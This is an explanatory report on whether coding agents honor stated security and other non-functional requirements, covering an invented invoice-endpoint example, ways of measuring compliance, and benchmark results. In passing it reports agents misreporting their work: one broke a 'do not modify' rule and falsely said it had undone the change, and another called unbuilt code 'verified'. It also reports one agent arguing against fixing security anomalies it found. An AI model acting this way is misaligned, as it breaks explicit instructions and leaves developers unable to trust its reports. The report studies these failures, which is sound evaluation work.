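# Do coding agents honor the non-functional requirements they are given?

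## What it means for a coding agent to honor a requirement

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and reacting to the results. Developers describe the change they want in ordinary language, and the agent makes it. According to Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), the first such tools appeared around 2023 and came into wide use in early 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Code. Their paper, *Inference After Coding Agents*, cites an estimate of $34 billion in annualized spending on AI coding applications by September 2026.

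Requests for software usually come with conditions. For example, a developer who wants a download page also wants it to show customers only their own files. Whether agents honor such conditions when a shortcut would get the software working sooner depends on what counts as giving an agent a condition and what counts as honoring it. Both are harder to define than they seem, partly because of how agents work.

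### From request to finished change

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. Its tools, instructions and memory come from the harness, the program around the model. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions about the agent's role, tools and limits), the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final message or a tool request, such as to read a file or run the tests. If it returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the record and sends everything back, since the model retains nothing between calls. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) documents this design with a minimal agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. Codex follows the same cycle, as Bolin (2026)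 explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent typically handles the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

In this loop, a requirement is text in the prompt, and the model decides when the work is done. Tests give clear feedback, and a failing test tends to start another round. A requirement about who may read an invoice produces no feedback unless someone has written a test for it or the model checks it unprompted.

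The harness also affects the result. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, kept one model fixed and ran 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on 50 bug-fixing tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. They did not measure compliance with requirements, but they note that a harness update can change which tools the agent has and what context the model sees. A finding that an agent ignored a requirement therefore applies to the model in the particular harness tested.

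### Two kinds of requirement

Software engineers divide requirements into functional and non-functional. According to *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (2026), a literature review, functional requirements specify "system functionalities and features", and non-functional requirements describe how the system should perform its functions. Non-functional requirements cover speed, safety and security. This report uses the term broadly to also include conditions on how developers build the software, such as which database it must use.

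Four security terms recur in this subject. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, defines authentication, authorization and least privilege. Authentication verifies who somebody is, for instance with a password. Authorization verifies that this person may do what they are asking to do, so a user can pass the first check and still fail the second. Least privilege means giving users, and the accounts that programs use, only the permissions they need for the job. The fourth term, input validation, means checking that data from outside has the expected form before the program acts on it.

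The boundary between functional and non-functional requirements is blurry. The security requirement "Only the owner may read an invoice" describes behavior, and a tester can check it much like a feature. But as with other non-functional requirements, the software's visible features can work even if it isn't met.

### An invoice endpoint

Take an invented case. A company has a web application where customers log in to see their bills. A developer asks an agent to add an endpoint (an address at which the application answers requests) for downloading the files that belong to an invoice, and states three requirements:

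1. Only the owner of an invoice may read it.
2. The database account behind the endpoint may read the invoices table and nothing else.
3. The endpoint rejects file names that contain path parts, such as a slash or two dots.

Here is a quick version:

```python
db = connect(user="admin", password=ADMIN_PASSWORD)

@app.get("/invoices/{invoice_id}/download")
def download(invoice_id: int, file: str, user=Depends(logged_in_user)):
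    row = db.execute("SELECT folder FROM invoices WHERE id = %s",
                     (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
    return FileResponse(row["folder"] + "/" + file)
```

The code looks up the folder that holds the invoice's files and returns the file the customer named. In a demo, the developer logs in as a customer, opens invoice 1041 and gets the right PDF.

It breaks all three requirements. The code checks that the user is logged in but not that the user owns the invoice, so a customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address gets another customer's invoice. OWASP illustrates the same flaw with a bank account number in a web address. The flaw is listed as number 639 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness.

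Customers will not notice the second breach until an attacker exploits another vulnerability in the service and gains the admin account's access, which presumably lets them read and change every table.

The third lets a customer ask for a file named `../1042/invoice.pdf`. The two dots mean "one folder up", so if the invoice folders are side by side, the request leaves folder 1041 and reaches folder 1042. Fixing the owner check doesn't prevent this, because the customer does own invoice 1041.

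Fixing the first and third breaches takes a few lines of code that add an owner condition to the database query and check the file name. Fixing the second takes more work, because the agent has to create a new database account, grant it one permission, store its password and change the connection, even though the admin connection already works.

### Why feature tests miss the difference

An ordinary test of this feature logs in as the owner, requests an existing file and compares the result with the expected one. Both the quick version and the careful version pass, because the test never does what the requirements forbid. OWASP's *Requirements-driven Testing* separates positive tests, which verify that the stated security controls work, from negative tests, which try misuse and abuse. Requesting invoice 1042 as the wrong customer would expose the first breach, and requesting a name with two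 dots would expose the third. Requests to a correctly working endpoint are not enough to check the database account, so someone has to inspect the account's permissions or try to read another table with it.

Tests of non-functional requirements may well be scarce. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects target them. Those projects build agents, so the figure does not carry over directly to the code that agents write for others, but it suggests that a developer's test suite might contain few such tests. If the suite has none, an agent that keeps working until every test passes can stop at the quick version.

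### Where a requirement can stand

For an agent to honor a requirement, the text has to reach the model, which can happen in several ways. The developer can type it into the user prompt with the request. The maker of the harness, or a company that runs its own agents, can put it in the system prompt. A team can add it to a context file, which holds standing instructions for agents and is kept in the repository, usually as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The requirement can also appear in an ordinary project document, such as a security policy or a design note.

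A requirement's priority depends on where it is stated. In Codex, every item in the prompt has a role, and Bolin lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, but an explicit request from the user overrides any of these files. So if the context file requires a restricted database account and the developer types "just use the admin connection for now", an agent that uses the admin connection is still following its instructions.

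Some of these rules resemble the ones in the invoice example. A sample rule from Anthropic requires input validation on all API endpoints and loads only when the agent works with matching files. GitLab's *AGENTS.md customization files* includes the rule "Always validate user input". Teams write such rules less often than instructions for getting the code to run. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories, and its content analysis found instructions about testing in 75.9% of files and about security in 14.8%. Some teams whose files don't mention security may state those requirements elsewhere or rely on the agent to know them.

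A project document is the weakest of the four places to state a requirement, since the harness does not normally load it. The agent sees it only if it opens the file or a context file imports it. A requirement counts as stated when it is written somewhere the agent reads, so even a firmly worded policy does not count if it sits in a folder the agent never opened. Vague wording makes it less clear whether a requirement was stated. "Follow security best practices" arguably covers the owner check, but few people would say it specifies which tables the database account may read.

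### Four outcomes

Suppose the finished endpoint connects as admin, or lets a customer climb into another folder. Several histories could lie behind it.

The developer may have asked only for a download endpoint, leaving the agent to guess that the requirement applied. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested what changes when an agent receives the requirements. He calls it a specification failure when an agent writes insecure code because it was not told that a property was required, as distinct from a capability failure, where the model could not implement the property.

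In the invoice example, an agent might read the rule about file names and write code that deletes every `../` from the name. If a customer then sends `....//`, the code deletes the `../` inside it and leaves `../`. This is a capability failure because the agent addressed the requirement but got it wrong. Farinha's cases include a validator that rejected every valid expression. An agent's environment can also limit it. Without permission to create database accounts, it cannot meet the second requirement, however capable the model is.

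An agent can also keep the requirement but break the feature. Suppose the endpoint connects through an account that can read only the invoices table, but the application also looks up the customer's language in another table before each download. The database refuses the lookup, and the customer gets an error page. Farinha documents a real case with a login service. The instructions told the model to reject unknown fields, and its code did so. The benchmark's test then logged in with a name field that the service's specification did not list, and the code turned a valid user away. The test was at least as much at fault as the code.

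In the remaining outcome, the agent dropped the requirement. It read the rule about the database account and could have followed it, but delivered code that uses the admin connection. It may have tried the restricted account first and switched back after a permission error, or it may never have tried. The term "dropped" applies whatever the reason. The agent may have prioritized another goal, or the rule may no longer have had any influence by the time the agent wrote the code.

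Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe an incident in which a coding agent broke an explicit rule, although the rule concerned the agent's conduct more than the software's security. A developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent then falsely reported that it had undone the change. Constraint violations were one of the three most frequent types among the 547 incidents that they confirmed from public issue reports. Because users file such reports when something has gone wrong, the incidents show that agents break stated rules in ordinary work but can't be used to estimate how often.

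### Telling them apart

The finished code alone is poor evidence of whether the agent honored a requirement. The admin connection looks the same whether the developer never mentioned database accounts or the agent disregarded the rule about them. The table lists the evidence each outcome leaves.

| Outcome | Did the requirement reach the model? | Safeguard in the finished code | Feature | Evidence that would settle it |
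|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never stated | No | Usually missing | Works | The full prompt and a list of the files the agent read |
| Beyond the agent's ability | Yes | Missing or faulty | May or may not work | Repeated runs that fail even with no shortcut on offer |
| Kept while a feature broke | Yes | Present and effective | Broken | Misuse tests that pass beside feature tests that fail |
| Dropped | Yes | Missing, weakened or removed | Usually works | The session log, plus other runs in which the same agent meets the requirement |

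The hardest distinction is between an agent that could not meet a requirement and one that dropped it. One faulty file-name check proves little, since an agent that writes the check correctly in nine runs out of ten has the ability. The best evidence comes from testing the same model and harness on the same requirement, once with an easy way around it and once without. If the agent sets up the restricted account when no admin connection exists and skips it when one does, inability does not explain the failure. A session log can also help, for example when it shows a working restricted account that the agent later replaced.

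Much of the public record lacks these materials. Al Hasan and Biswas found that issue reports often omit the exact prompt, so they did not try to infer what users had intended. Without the prompt, a complaint about insecure code could belong in the first row of the table or the last.

Only the last row is clearly a failure to honor an instruction. In the first row the developer gave no instruction, but the leak still harms the customer, and one can reasonably expect a competent programmer to add an owner check unasked. An agent that kept the restricted account and broke the download did honor the requirement, though the developer may or may not have wanted that tradeoff. When an agent is unable to meet a requirement, much depends on what it reports. If it could not create the account and told the developer so, the requirement is unmet but the developer can act on it. If it connected as admin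 and announced that all three requirements were in place, it misreported its work, which is a separate fault even if it could not have created the account.

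## How compliance is measured

Researchers check whether an agent met a requirement by running hidden tests or attacks against the finished software, scanning its source code, asking another language model to judge, or reading the log of the agent's actions. These methods often disagree about the same code, so a figure for how often agents write secure code means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

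### Hidden tests and live exploits

A hidden test suite is a set of pass-or-fail tests that researchers run on the agent's files after the agent has stopped. Because the agent never sees the tests, it can't write code just to pass them. Security benchmarks often have two suites per task, a functional suite that tests the features and a security suite that tests whether the code can be misused.

The tests used to measure compliance also need to be checked. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built tasks from known vulnerabilities and ran functional and security tests on a vulnerable and a repaired version of each program. They required the functional tests to pass on both versions, and the security tests to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one. Security tests that meet these conditions detect the known vulnerability, but they can still miss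 others that nobody wrote a test for.

A live exploit is a security test that attacks the running program and checks whether the attack worked, for instance whether the server returned a secret file. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a vulnerability, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the code is safe. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) used a language model to write exploits for 394 suspected weaknesses in Python files. No attempt worked for 208 of them, but the paper does not count those as safe, since a different attack, or the same attack in another environment, might have worked.

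A program's output doesn't always show whether it blocked an attack. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive a malicious file path, return nothing and exit normally. Only the execution trace, a record of which statements ran, shows that one program tried to open the file while the other rejected the path.

### The arithmetic of a score

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks. Its solutions pass the functional tests on *F* of them and pass both suites on *B*. Three rates follow:

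$$\text{functional pass rate} = \frac{F}{N} \qquad \text{joint pass rate} = \frac{B}{N} \qquad \text{secure share among correct} = \frac{B}{F}$$

The joint pass rate is the product of the other two. Some papers report the complement of the secure share, 1 − *B*/*F*. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) calls this the conditional vulnerability rate.

The secure share can rise without the agent producing one more safe program. Take an invented set of 100 tasks, which an agent attempts once with a plain prompt and once with a long security instruction:

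| | Plain prompt | Security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 40 | 40 |
| Works but is insecure | 40 | 10 |
| Does not work | 20 | 50 |
| Functional pass rate | 80% | 50% |
| Joint pass rate | 40% | 40% |
| Secure share among correct | 50% | 80% |

The secure share went from 50% to 80% because 30 insecure programs stopped working. A broken program may leak less, but the developer has no more usable secure software than before. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also found that techniques for making generated code safer improved security mainly by deleting the vulnerable code or generating irrelevant output, which broke programs that had worked.

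Two models can have the same secure share but different joint rates. Wu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both had a secure share of 24.5%. GLM-5.3 had a joint rate of 21.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's was 18.0% because it completed fewer tasks.

The share of tasks that pass the security tests alone is more misleading. A security test passes when a forbidden effect, such as sending someone the wrong invoice, does not occur. Wu and colleagues note that an attempt that implements nothing therefore passes every security test, and they use the joint rate as their headline figure. They also tried to prevent this by making a suite fail if it cannot run, and they withdrew seven vulnerability scenarios in which an agent that had changed nothing still earned credit.

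The same problem can appear when a program exists but can't be reached. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, gave models security warnings while they wrote web backends for BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks the finished applications. The most frequent warning flagged a network setting that the task required. Models that followed it typically produced applications that neither the functional tests nor the exploits could reach. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that an exploit broke fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that were both functional and secure also fell, from 38.9% to 28.6%. Among applications that passed the functional tests, the secure share was nearly unchanged, at about 59% before and 60% after.

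Scores also depend on what counts as a success. In Python, GPT-5 passed 72.7% of the individual security tests that Patir and colleagues ran, but it passed every security test in only 34.5% of tasks, and every security and functional test in 14.8%. For a requirement such as the owner check, the all-or-nothing count is more informative because an attacker needs only one request to get through.

Finally, a study can allow one attempt or many. De Moura and colleagues drew 100 solutions per task and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is both working and secure. If *b* of *n* solutions succeed, the estimate for a task is

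$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that *k* solutions drawn at random include no success. With 10 successes in 100, this gives 10% for a single attempt and 99.9% for 50 attempts. The single-attempt figure describes what a developer who accepts the first answer gets. The 50-attempt figure is closer to a measure of ability, so a model that scores low on the first and high on the second probably isn't failing because it can't write the code.

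### Scanning the source code

A static analyzer, such as CodeQL, Semgrep or Bandit, checks source code without running it and returns alerts, each naming a rule and the line that triggered it. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) points out that analyzers need few resources, give the same answer every time and cover paths that no test exercises. They work best when the flaw is dangerous code, such as a database query built from raw user input. According to *SPLASH* (2026), a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. The missing owner check in the invoice endpoint is an example.

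Static analyzers can miss most of the weaknesses that manual inspection finds. *SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) tested GitHub Copilot, then a code-completion tool built on OpenAI's Codex model, on 130 Python prompts that each targeted one weakness. Manual inspection found the targeted weakness in 73.84% of the samples, while CodeQL flagged it in 18.46% and Bandit in 10.77%. These figures are outdated as a description of Copilot, but later studies still find large gaps between detection methods.

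*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared analyzers with human labels on 1,080 samples from GPT-4o. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure and the reviewers 61%, but they agreed on only 65% of individual samples. The totals were close because Semgrep's missed vulnerabilities and false alarms nearly cancelled out. CodeQL classified 80% as secure and matched the reviewers on 61%.

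How well static analyzers detect insecure code also depends on the choice of tasks. On SecEvalPlus, a set of Python tasks that rarely trigger alerts, Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep and Bandit together flagged only 4.2–5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were selected because they do trigger alerts, the analyzers caught 80–94% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged so many secure ones that an alert was weak evidence that a program was insecure.

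An analyzer is an especially poor measure of code that a model wrote with that analyzer's help. In all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, guidance based on analyzers significantly raised the share of working programs with no analyzer alerts, but a separate language-model judge found a significant security gain in only two of the 12.

Another way to check analyzers is to try to exploit the code. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed a working exploit in 83 (12.7%) of 654 Python files in which Bandit and Semgrep found nothing. That rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary agent code, because most of the confirmed cases came from one dataset of adversarial examples and the same model proposed and confirmed the weaknesses. Analyzers can also flag code that nobody could exploit. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analyzers and found that only 11.8% are claimed to have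 detected any exploitable vulnerability.

Pattern matching, a cruder way to scan code, searches the files for a word or text pattern. This works well for a rule about the text itself, such as a ban on importing a certain library. For a rule about behavior, it can accept code that breaks the rule and reject code that follows it. A search for `owner_id` would accept an endpoint that loads the owner's ID but never compares it with the user's, and it would reject one that does the comparison in a helper function under another name.

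Wu and colleagues found that many existing security tests for known vulnerabilities relied on searching the source code for text, and one suite passed after they added a single comment line. To catch such tests in their own benchmark, they pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable program as comments. The program behaved as before, so any security suite that passed it was matching text.

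### Verdicts from language models

A language-model judge receives the code and a set of criteria, sometimes with a record of the program running, and returns a verdict. It can assess requirements that are hard to write tests for, and one judge can cover many programming languages. However, its verdicts vary with the prompt and context, and a judge that only reads code doesn't observe what the program does, as *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* notes.

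Judgments of compliance depend heavily on how narrow the question is. Lunghi and colleagues asked whether a program contained any vulnerability that someone could exploit in the context of the task. Two experienced software engineers reviewed 50 programs and agreed on only 33 (66%). One called 30 programs secure and the other 17. The judge agreed with the two engineers on 74% and 72% of the programs, at least as often as they agreed with each other. This gives the judge some support, but the engineers' disagreement means there was no firm human answer to compare it with.

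Patir and colleagues asked their judge a narrower question, whether an attack had succeeded, and gave it the code, the attack, the execution trace and the required outcome. The judge reached an F1 score of about 0.9 against human labels, where 1 means no misses or false alarms. Two stronger models scored about the same. Scores were lower for code injection and SQL injection, roughly 0.67 to 0.75, but each category had only five or six cases.

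Human reviewers show a similar pattern. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers looked for one named weakness per sample and reached a kappa of 0.94, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The two engineers who were given the open question reached 0.36. The studies differ in other ways. For example, Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers discussed their disagreements. Still, a judge is likely to be more reliable on "only the owner may read an invoice" than on "the code is secure".

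### Rules about how the agent works

Some requirements are about how the agent works and can't be seen in the finished code. For example, a team may want the agent to reproduce a bug before fixing it, or may forbid it from using a tool that connects to the production database.

Compliance with some requirements cannot be checked from the final files. An agent told to write a failing test before correcting a function might instead correct the function first and then add a test that has never failed. Both orders can produce identical files, so no test, exploit or scan of those files can distinguish them. The files also cannot show whether the agent read from the production database, because reading leaves the repository unchanged.

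Checkers measure compliance using the harness's record of tool calls and their results, which shows what the agent did and in what order. A short program can search the record for the name of a forbidden tool. Checking whether the agent reproduced a bug before fixing it takes more judgment. The checker has to find a failing run before the first edit to the function, then decide whether the failure came from the bug or from something else, such as a missing package.

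A log of tool calls can miss violations. If the agent puts a forbidden command inside a script, the log may show only that the script ran, so the checker also has to read the script, because searching the log for the command would find nothing.

Measuring compliance requires the session record, because the agent's closing message can be wrong. In one session that Wu and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-V4-Pro described its file as "complete and verified against all spec requirements", but the record contained no successful build. The agent had tried to compile the project, failed because it had no network access, and reread the file instead. The code could not have compiled anyway, because it called a method that does not exist.

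### When the check itself is wrong

A test can fail code for being stricter than the test's author expected, as with Farinha's login service, which rejected unknown fields. The same could happen with the invoice endpoint. Suppose a security test requests another customer's invoice and passes only if the endpoint returns "forbidden". A careful agent might write the endpoint to return "not found" instead, so that outsiders can't learn which invoices exist. The code would then fail the test even though it protects the customer at least as well.

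Patir and colleagues avoid this by specifying only what the attack must not achieve. A program can comply by rejecting a malicious path, cleaning it up or passing it to a safe library. Tests that check for one particular response can also be too lenient. Wu and colleagues describe a file-deletion test in another benchmark, SALLM, that checks for an expected error message but not whether the protected file still exists. Code that prints the message and deletes the file anyway would presumably pass.

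When strict code fails a test, the code is sometimes at fault. The BaxBench applications that became unreachable, for example, had violated an explicit instruction about the network setting. Someone has to check the task's requirements to decide whether the code or the test is wrong.

Even a sound security test may not measure the requirement the developer stated. Security benchmarks usually look for weaknesses from the CWE catalogue, often one per task. Firouzi and Ghafari warn that samples they labeled secure may contain other weaknesses, and de Moura and colleagues use "secure" to mean only that code passed a set of targeted tests. A narrow test suite can also pass code that is only partly defended. When Patir and colleagues audited ten failures to control input, nine of the programs had a guard that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack in the test. Some of them might have passed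 if the test had used a different attack.

A study of compliance needs at least one check derived from the text of each requirement, in addition to any tests for known weaknesses. Suppose an agent adds the owner check and the file-name check to the invoice endpoint but keeps the admin connection. The endpoint passes the tests for both weaknesses but breaks the rule about the database account. Other requirements, such as using a particular database, may not correspond to any weakness in the catalogue.

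## What agents write when security is left unstated

According to Wu and colleagues, the 2021 paper *Asleep at the Keyboard?* reported that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's security-relevant completions were vulnerable. Researchers have since run similar tests on coding agents, using prompts that describe the features they want but don't mention security. These tests provide a baseline, the level of security a developer gets without asking for it. They can't show whether agents follow security requirements, because the prompts contain none.

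### Rewriting code that once had a flaw

Wu and colleagues published a broad baseline of this kind, the Last Secure Code Benchmark (LSCBench), in October 2026. For each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, they removed the code around the flaw and had agents write it again, varying the amount removed to create three tasks. Function tasks remove only the functions that contained the flaw (155 lines on average), file tasks remove the whole files (1,782 lines), and repository tasks usually remove a larger part of the project or all of it (4,120 lines). The specifications for the 450 tasks describe what the code must do and never mention security. Five security experts checked that the specifications neither gave away the fix nor pushed the agent toward the vulnerable design.

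Six agents attempted every task once. They wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined rate, 25.1%, but it wrote working code for 91.1% of the tasks, so most of its working code was vulnerable. It avoided the flaw at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. On 252 of the 450 tasks, no agent wrote code that was both working and secure.

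These rates describe hard cases. Every task comes from code in which a developer had already made a security mistake. Of the 150 tasks, 115 come from public vulnerabilities, which were chosen with a preference for large projects and fixes that span many files and lines. Agents presumably do better on ordinary requests, many of which offer little opportunity for a security flaw.

LSCBench gives the agent a project that already contains the flaw. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the agent the version from before a developer introduced the flaw, with a neutral description of the change the developer was making. To find that change for each known vulnerability, an algorithm searched the project's history for one that might have caused it. The researchers then ran a known exploit on the versions before and after the change, and kept the case only if the exploit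 failed before and worked after. Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks in 41 C and C++ projects.

The best combination, the SWE-agent harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a functional pass rate of 46.7% and a joint pass rate of 23.8%. The joint rate is probably somewhat too low, because a solution also failed if Semgrep raised a new alert, and a manual review found that about half of the sampled alerts were false. The models date from 2025, so the absolute figures are old. We also can't use them to judge whether agents are more careless than people, because Chen and colleagues chose only cases in which a human had failed, which leaves no human success rate for comparison.

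### Policies that nobody wrote down

The LSCBench results vary greatly by type of weakness. The table pools the attempts of all six models.

| Weakness | What secure code has to do | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system command injection | Keep user input from running as a command | 91.7% | 34.7% |
| Memory errors | Check sizes, empty values and whether memory is still in use | 77.5% | 34.3% |
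| Path traversal | Keep file access inside the permitted folder | 88.0% | 23.1% |
| Missing owner check (CWE-639) | Refuse a user who requests someone else's record | 98.4% | 19.8% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch from places the user should not reach | 89.7% | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave sensitive data out of the output | 88.2% | 0.7% |

Two of these flaws appear in the quick version of the invoice endpoint. When nobody mentioned ownership, agents almost always built a working feature but added an effective owner check only about one time in five. They did slightly better at keeping file access inside the permitted folder.

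Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a defense is part of ordinary good coding. A good agent includes a bounds check unasked because it is part of writing a loop well. In one task, agents had to write a service that runs a system command built from stored fields. Four of the six models passed the command's parts as a list, so there was no shell to interpret an injected command, while the other two built one string for the shell. Passing a list took no extra work and didn't require knowing who would use the service.

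Other defenses depend on a policy about who may access what. One task came from LocalAI, a program that serves AI models and fetches files from user-supplied addresses. The specification called for resolving and reading local file addresses, and all six models wrote code that would read any file on the server. The original fix restricts reading to the models folder.

The policy explanation fits the LocalAI case better than some others. In a task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software, agents wrote a configuration structure with a password field. The specification did not say how to label the fields for output. All six models copied the labeling of neighboring fields, so the tool printed the password in its reports, and no agent remarked during its session that the value was a password. An agent could have inferred from the field's name alone, without a written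 policy, that the password should stay out of the reports, whereas which folder LocalAI may read depends more on how its owner deploys it.

### More steps, larger tasks and different harnesses

In LSCBench, agents that took more steps generally did not write more secure code. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and secured the most tasks, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many steps and secured fewer tasks. Other differences between the models could explain this, but secure and vulnerable solutions also took about the same number of steps for a given model and task size, with two exceptions among the repository tasks. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly determine the security of the code while writing it and seldom improve it in a later round of checking.

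In one attempt, Kimi-K3 used the extra steps to test a service it had written for importing configuration files. It ran 33 checks of its own and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, but none of the checks used a malicious file. The service read uploaded files with a parser that lets a file create arbitrary objects on the server, and all four hidden attacks succeeded. The security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts per model and found that Kimi-K3 tended to treat the specification as a complete list of requirements. They also found that when its own tests turned up a security anomaly, it gave reasons not to fix it.

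Larger tasks lowered the functional pass rate of every model, but the joint rate rose for some models and fell for others. Between function and repository tasks, it rose from 20.0% to 30.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and from 22.0% to 26.7% for Claude Fable 5. It fell from 22.7% to 16.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which completed far fewer of the large tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code is inclined to reproduce the old design, whereas an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks. GPT-5.6-Sol's results fit this explanation, but the effect doesn't hold for every model, since GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max did slightly worse on the large tasks.

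Patir and colleagues tested whether agents do better than plain models, which answer once without tools. Each of their 307 tasks consists of a written description and an empty workspace. The table shows the joint pass rates in Python.

| System | Model | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 24.3% |
| Plain model | GPT-5 | 14.8% |
| Plain model | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.4 | 9.5% |
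| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.9% |

Codex beat plain GPT-5, while OpenHands and Claude Code did worse than the plain models from the same companies. The same was true in C++ and JavaScript. The comparison with plain GPT-5 is loose because the agents ran a newer model, GPT-5.4. Comparing Codex with OpenHands is more informative because both ran that model. OpenHands spent more than half of its actions on chores such as listing directories and looking for an AGENTS.md file, which don't help in an empty folder as they would in a real project. When the agents tested their work, they wrote the tests themselves, so they had no reason to revise a partial safeguard that passed. Patir and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks without an existing codebase, but most professional work has one.

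### Newer and larger models

de Moura and colleagues followed seven model families through three successive versions each, 32 models in all. The models wrote single functions for 119 short tasks that involve a security risk but don't mention it. The study measures the gap between the functional and the joint pass rate, which is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure.

Newer models wrote more secure code. In every family, the newest flagship had a higher joint pass rate than the first. The gap between functional and joint pass rates also narrowed significantly in every family, whether measured on a single attempt, on 50 attempts per task, or both, but no family closed it. On a single attempt, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's single-attempt gap barely changed because its models improved greatly at both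 functionality and security.

The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 64 points in LSCBench. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including the harness, the length of the code and the difficulty of the flaws. The short tasks are also old enough that newer models may have seen them in training. A small gap on short functions is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small for changes to a real project.

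Progress was also uneven across weaknesses. Nearly every model, old or new, wrote outside input into log files without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. Some new versions introduced a flaw that earlier ones had avoided. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek tended to replace a plain text search with a more flexible pattern search, which let users supply a pattern that ties up the program.

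Only nine of 22 comparisons between a flagship model and a smaller, cheaper model from the same family showed a significant difference. The smaller model was less secure in eight of those nine. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower single-attempt gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Agent Security League, a public ranking of harness and model combinations, includes more recent models. Endor Labs, which runs the ranking, also sells security tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects, built on the academic benchmark SusVibes. In each task, the agent rewrites code that was once part of a security fix, but it isn't told this.

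As of September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had a functional pass rate of 87.2% and a joint pass rate (both correct and secure) of 37.4%, while GPT-6 Astra in Codex had 82.1% and 34.1% (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). The highest joint rate on the leaderboard that Endor Labs published on June 10 was 24.0%. About 42% of each new model's correct solutions were secure, compared with about 30% for Claude Fable 5.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

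However, the League's prompt includes a generic reminder to follow security best practices, so its scores may overstate how well the same agents would do without one. The harness also affects scores. Later in June, Endor Labs found a joint rate of 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor and 19.0% in Claude Code.

### Remembered fixes and remembered flaws

The League's tasks come from public projects, so a model may have seen the correct fix in training. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that confirmed 182 cases in which an agent recovered the published fix instead of working one out. In 137 of them, the model reproduced the fix from memory. The evidence included long comments repeated word for word and official vulnerability numbers that were not in the task.

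The League excludes remembered fixes from its scores, which can change the ranking. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that excluding them lowered Claude Opus 5's joint rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%, which put Fable 5.1 ahead. Endor Labs identifies remembered fixes with an automated pipeline and a language-model judge, so the corrected scores depend on how well those detect recall.

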